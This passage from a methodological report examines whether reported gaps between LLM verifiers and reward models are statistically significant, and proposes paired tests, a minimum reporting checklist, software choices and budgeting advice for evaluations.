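| Chen, MATH-500 and AIME | At most 3.6 | At most 18 of 500 questions | Open |
| *Reasoning State Propagation*, MATH part of ProcessBench | 4.2 (F1) | 1,000 solutions | Open |

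Three of the 13 leads (23%) are too small, eight (62%) are open and two (15%) are clear. Excluding the five leads from ThinkPRM's paper changes these shares little. Of the remaining eight leads, two are too small, five are open and one is clear.

The significance of two of the open leads depends on the missing counts of disagreements. On the physics questions, ThinkPRM's lead of seven would be significant in an exact test only if the two verifiers disagreed on at most nine of the 86 questions. On the programming problems, a lead of nine would be significant only with at most 17 disagreements out of 200. Under Wang's rule, two unrelated models scoring near 60% would disagree on about 21 of the physics questions. Verifiers that choose from the same candidates should disagree less often, so the rule may overestimate disagreement here.

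If the rule holds for all eight open leads, about two would be significant in a paired test. They are the 4.2-point lead on ProcessBench and the 3.6-point gain reported by Chen and colleagues, provided this gain came from MATH-500 and not the much smaller AIME set. Perhaps four of the 13 leads would then survive.

Even a clear lead can depend on choices that a significance test does not cover. On the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, ThinkPRM led its own base model, used as a judge, by 14.5 and 17.9 points. But in an appendix, Khalifa and colleagues report that the judge scored higher, at 77.7 and 76.6, when the prompt asked for the first wrong step. This reduces ThinkPRM's leads to 9.6 and 9.1 points, which are still more than four standard errors each. The wording of the baseline's prompt thus accounted for a third of one lead and half of the other. With the new prompt, 17% to 18% of the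 judge's outputs contained no usable verdict, compared with 2.3% for ThinkPRM, so some of the remaining lead may come from following the output format rather than from judging mathematics better.

The PrincipiaBench score behind two of the leads is also less precise than you would expect from 2,158 problems. It is an unweighted average of four parts, and two of them appear to be small. The published scores for one part, ARB, are nearly all multiples of 1/376, which fits 47 problems with eight answers each. The same reasoning gives 110 problems for the physics part. ARB would then make up 2% of the problems but a quarter of the score. If half of the variance is question noise, the formula for category averages gives an unpaired standard error of about 2 points for the gap between two models. The 14.8-point lead is about seven standard errors, but the 1.6-point lead is less than one.

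In the paper's main results for its training data, its 7-billion-parameter model scored 22.9% on PrincipiaBench, compared with 21.2% for the best earlier model built on the same base. Without pairing, this lead is again less than one standard error, while the improvement over the base model, which scored 12.8%, is about five standard errors.

These shares do not estimate the share for the whole field, because six papers are too few and most were chosen for earlier sections to illustrate a particular problem. The 13 leads are not independent observations, since several come from the same paper and sometimes from the same trained verifier. The direction of the bias is unclear. Papers with weak statistics may be overrepresented, but the table uses the largest gap when a paper reports several settings, and authors tend to report numbers for their best results.

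The classes also leave out training noise, so even a clear lead is a result about two finished systems.

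## What a sound comparison should report

Eight of the 13 leads in the previous section remained unresolved because the papers did not report how many questions each system got right that the other got wrong, two counts that fit on one line. Several organizations now ask evaluators to report uncertainty, but their advice is general and sometimes contradictory.

### What venues and governments ask for

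NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has authors fill in a checklist for each paper. In the 2025 version, authors state whether they report error bars or other information about statistical significance. They should say which source of variation the error bars capture, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. They may also answer "no" and explain why, and the instructions list needing too much computation as an example of a good reason.

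In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide to benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, for public comment. According to Arawjo, NIST asks for confidence intervals in the draft. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's announcement of the draft, describes the guide's practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary.

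The Canadian AI Safety Institute wants confidence intervals in almost all evaluations, according to its guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED). In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%, which matches the Wilson formula. The institute compares this model with one that scores 87 and notes that when the intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to prefer either model.

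The conclusion is reasonable for a four-question lead, but checking for overlap would miss some larger leads that a paired test would detect.

The institute belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member network of government bodies that published its own guide in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* advises evaluators to weigh statistical power against cost when choosing the number of questions and repeated trials. It gives no formula for this and does not cover how to interpret results.

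Miller proposes one table that gives the number of questions and clusters in each benchmark, and a second that gives the paired gap between two systems, its standard error, its 95% confidence interval and the correlation between the systems' scores. In Miller's invented example, one model leads by 3.1 and 2.7 points on two benchmarks, and the other leads by 2.5 points on a third. Only the 2.5-point lead is statistically significant, because that benchmark has 5,000 questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running ten seeds on small tests and releasing code, prompts and model outputs.

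### Where the recommendations conflict

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend reporting the standard deviation between seeds, while Miller recommends the standard error. Arawjo prefers 95% intervals, because standard errors assume a normal distribution and make overconfident conclusions more likely. The choice can change the error bar by a factor of more than four. For the smaller DeepSeek model on AIME'24, the standard deviation between runs was 4.8 points. The standard error of its ten-run average was 1.5 points as an estimate of its score on those 30 problems, and 6.9 points as an estimate of its score on similar problems.

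A second NIST report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), helps to choose between the last two. It separates benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the questions on the test, from generalized accuracy, which concerns all questions of that kind. NIST tested 22 models and notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A paper can report both kinds of error bar if it labels them.

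The second conflict is between tests and intervals. Arawjo puts intervals first and lets users switch off p-values, whereas many reviewers expect a test. An interval is more useful because it also gives the plausible size of the gap, but the usual paired interval can contradict the exact test on small samples. For right-or-wrong scores, Arawjo recommends the Bonett-Price interval, which adds one imaginary question to each side's count of discordant questions. If A alone is right on *b* questions and B alone on *c*, let *p*₁ = (*b* + 1)/(*n* + 2) and *p*₂ = (*c* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The interval is

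*p*₁ − *p*₂ ± 1.96 × √([*p*₁ + *p*₂ − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²]/(*n* + 2))

In the earlier AIME example, where A alone solves four of 30 problems and B alone solves none, this interval runs from −2 to 27 points. It includes zero, in agreement with the exact test.

The third conflict, between Bayesian and frequentist methods, matters less than it seems for a simple comparison. In the running example, A alone is right on nine questions and B alone on four. If every value of A's true share of the disagreements is equally likely before the test, the probability that A is better is 91% after it. The mid-p version of McNemar's test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.18, and half of that exactly equals the remaining probability of 0.09. The two methods use the same evidence, but "91% likely to be better" sounds much stronger than "p = 0.18".

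Bayesian methods have a clearer advantage in complicated designs. Bowyer and colleagues found that on small tests with groups of related questions, even clustered standard errors gave intervals with the wrong coverage. Arawjo chose mainly frequentist methods because users find priors hard to set, many Bayesian methods need more computation, and readers may expect frequentist results.

Openness can also conflict with keeping a test secret. Hochlehnert and colleagues want all outputs released, while ISED recommends withholding a large share of test questions so that developers cannot train on them. Researchers can largely meet both demands by publishing an ID for each question and whether each system answered it correctly, which is enough for a paired test without revealing the questions.

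### A minimum report

A paper that compares two verifiers or reward models should give at least:

1. The number of questions, and the number of clusters if questions share a passage or source. For best-of-N, it should add how many questions had both right and wrong candidates.
2. Both scores, and the paired gap with a 95% interval and the name of the method.
3. The number of questions that only the first system got right, and the number that only the second got right.
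4. The number of runs per question, the number of models trained by each method, and which kinds of noise the interval includes.
5. The number of systems, checkpoints, prompts and settings tried, and whether the researchers chose among them on the test questions.
6. A file with the result for each question, system and run.

For the fifth item, the international network's guide has a useful rule that evaluators who adjust a test during the evaluation should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Papers that use a language model's labels should also report how those labels compare with human labels on a random sample.

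A typical paper would describe the running example in one sentence: "Verifier A outperforms B, raising accuracy from 80% to 85%." With some invented details filled in, the fuller version might read:

> On 100 unrelated problems, verifier A selected the right answer on 85 and verifier B on 80. The gap is 5 points (95% Bonett-Price interval: −2.5 to 12.3). A alone was right on nine problems and B alone on four (exact McNemar p = 0.27). Both verifiers ran once and chose from the same 32 candidates per problem. On 30 problems, the candidates included both right and wrong answers. Each method produced one trained verifier, so the interval does not include variation between training runs. The developers compared three checkpoints of A on other problems and tested only the best one here. The accompanying file has the results for each problem.

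The longer version does not support the word "outperforms", but it makes the result more useful to others. Suppose another group tests the same two verifiers on 100 new problems and finds a split of 12 to 4. Neither result is significant alone (p = 0.077 for the second), but readers can add the two splits to get 21 to 8 (p = 0.024), which they could not do from the scores alone.

### Software that does the calculations

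Three free Python packages cover most of these calculations. All of them need results for each question rather than final scores.

| Package | Suitable use | Main assumptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| evalstats | Comparing systems on 15 to 100 questions, including with model-made labels | Expects all systems to answer the same questions; gives no statistics below 15 questions |
| evalci | Paired tests on the output of common evaluation programs | Uses bootstrap intervals for the gap, which can be too narrow on small tests |
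| bayes_evals | Bayesian intervals for small tests | Needs a prior; its paired method deteriorates beyond about 125 questions |

Arawjo's evalstats chooses a method based on the type of data and the number of questions, and marks groups of systems that it can't distinguish statistically. It draws each interval as a band that fades toward the ends, with no dot for the average, because a dot encourages readers to treat the result as exact. Its correction for model-generated labels requires at least 50 items and doesn't yet work with repeated runs. The package also gives intervals for repeated runs, but Arawjo hasn't yet published a validation of them.

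In Chandrahas's evalci, one command compares two result files and prints a line with the gap, interval, p-value and number of questions. That covers much of the minimum report, but the user has to add the discordant counts and the number of systems tried. Its quick sample-size formula treats the two systems' results as unrelated, so it usually overestimates how many questions a paired test needs. The tool also has a slower simulation that accounts for some questions being harder for both systems.

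No package can work out training noise from a single trained model.

### How to spend a fixed budget

Before running the test, a researcher should decide whether the claim is about two finished systems or two training methods, and choose the smallest difference in scores that would matter. A small pilot with several answers per question then gives estimates of how much scores vary from question to question and from run to run. If the questions come in clusters, Miller advises drawing whole clusters for the pilot.

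**Add questions** while suitable ones are available, because only they reduce both question noise and run noise. If each new question has a cost, the best number of answers per question is

*K* = √(σ²*c*<sub>q</sub>/(ω²*c*<sub>a</sub>))

Here ω² is the question noise in the gap, σ² is the two systems' combined run noise for one answer each, *c*<sub>q</sub> is the cost of a new question, and *c*<sub>a</sub> is the cost of one answer from both systems. The formula comes from minimizing the variance, (ω² + σ²/*K*)/*n*, for a fixed total cost of *n*(*c*<sub>q</sub> + *Kc*<sub>a</sub>). If run noise is four times question noise and a question costs the same as a pair of answers, *K* is 2. If specialists must write the questions and each question costs 100 times as much as a pair of answers, *K* rises to 20.

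A comparison should collect **more answers per question** when no more questions are available, as on AIME. Miller recommends continuing until σ²/*K* is much smaller than ω², after which further answers change little. The right number depends on the test. NIST found that a set of models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks, one on simple tables and the other on logical fallacies. On the fallacy task, the models answered individual questions less consistently and their accuracy varied less between questions, so repeated answers would help more there.

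A verifier that gives a one-word verdict without written reasoning may not need repeated runs. Miller suggests scoring each question by the probability the model assigns to the right answer, which removes the noise between runs.

Researchers should train more than one model with each method when their claim is about the method and training noise is the largest part of the uncertainty. In the earlier example of two verifiers tested on 500 questions, doubling the number of questions would lower the standard error of the gap between methods only from 3.2 points to about 3.0, while training a second verifier with each method would lower it to 2.6 or less. A team that can't do this can still publish, but it should limit its claim to the two checkpoints.

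**A report should call two systems tied** only if they pass the equivalence test with the margin chosen at the start. If they fail it and the gap is not significant, the comparison is unresolved. In the running example, the 90% interval runs from about −1 to 11 points, so only someone who considers an 11-point gap unimportant could call A and B tied. A user who has to choose anyway can reasonably take the cheaper system, or A if they cost the same.

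Researchers should also fix the number of questions in advance. If they compare two equally accurate systems after every 100 questions and stop at the first p-value below 0.05, they will wrongly find a difference about 14% of the time by 500 questions. They can use the pilot's noise estimates to choose the sample size, but they should not extend a test because the gap looks promising.

### What it costs to use all 500 MATH problems

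The table adds processor time and precision to the first section's token estimate for a verifier that writes critiques of 32 candidates per problem. We assume that one graphics processor generates 2,000 tokens a second when it handles many critiques at once, and that two verifiers disagree on 13% of the problems.

| | 100 problems | 500 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques | 3,200 | 16,000 |
| Tokens | 3 to 16 million | 16 to 80 million |
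| Processor time | 0.4 to 2.2 hours | 2.2 to 11 hours |
| 95% interval for the gap | ±7.0 points | ±3.1 points |
| Smallest detectable gap | 10.1 points | 4.5 points |

Using the full set would halve the interval at modest expense. At $2 an hour, it would cost between $4 and $22 per verifier, plus the cost of generating the candidates. All the verifiers can use the same candidates. Testing six verifiers with two generators would take between one and six days on one processor.

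The same computing time could instead cover five runs on 100 problems. If differences between runs add four times as much variance to the gap as differences between questions, as Wang's results for MATH-500 suggest, the standard error would be about 2.1 points, compared with 1.6 for one run on all 500 problems.

Beam search takes much more compute. With 320 verifier calls per problem, the full set could take 22 to 111 hours per verifier, compared with 4 to 22 hours for 100 problems. Using a sample is easier to defend for beam search, as long as the paper doesn't use the results to rank verifiers that are 5 points apart.

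### Objections

Discordant counts, intervals and the number of variants tried require no new model runs, so the most common objection, the cost of computing, has little force against most of the minimum report. The objection is stronger for retraining and large beam searches, and a small laboratory may be unable to afford either. The international network calls it an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice. A cheap test is still useful if its interval reflects its uncertainty, since other groups can add their own results to it.

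Another objection, which is largely right, is that p-values give false comfort. A p-value does not account for a badly worded baseline prompt, a biased judge or a hidden search through 60 variants, and readers may take "p = 0.01" as approval of the whole experiment. Giving the interval first and stating which kinds of noise it includes should reduce this risk but won't remove it. Arawjo did not test evalstats on users and acknowledges that people might ignore uncertainty even when the software calculates it correctly.

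Stricter standards could slow publication, as some researchers fear, but most of the delay would come from extra training runs, since the calculations take minutes once the results for each question are in a file. The greater danger is that reviewers start to reject papers whose gaps are not significant, which would make published gaps too large on average. Reviewers can avoid this by requiring a full report of the comparison rather than a p-value below 0.05, and by checking that the paper's claims are no stronger than its interval allows.
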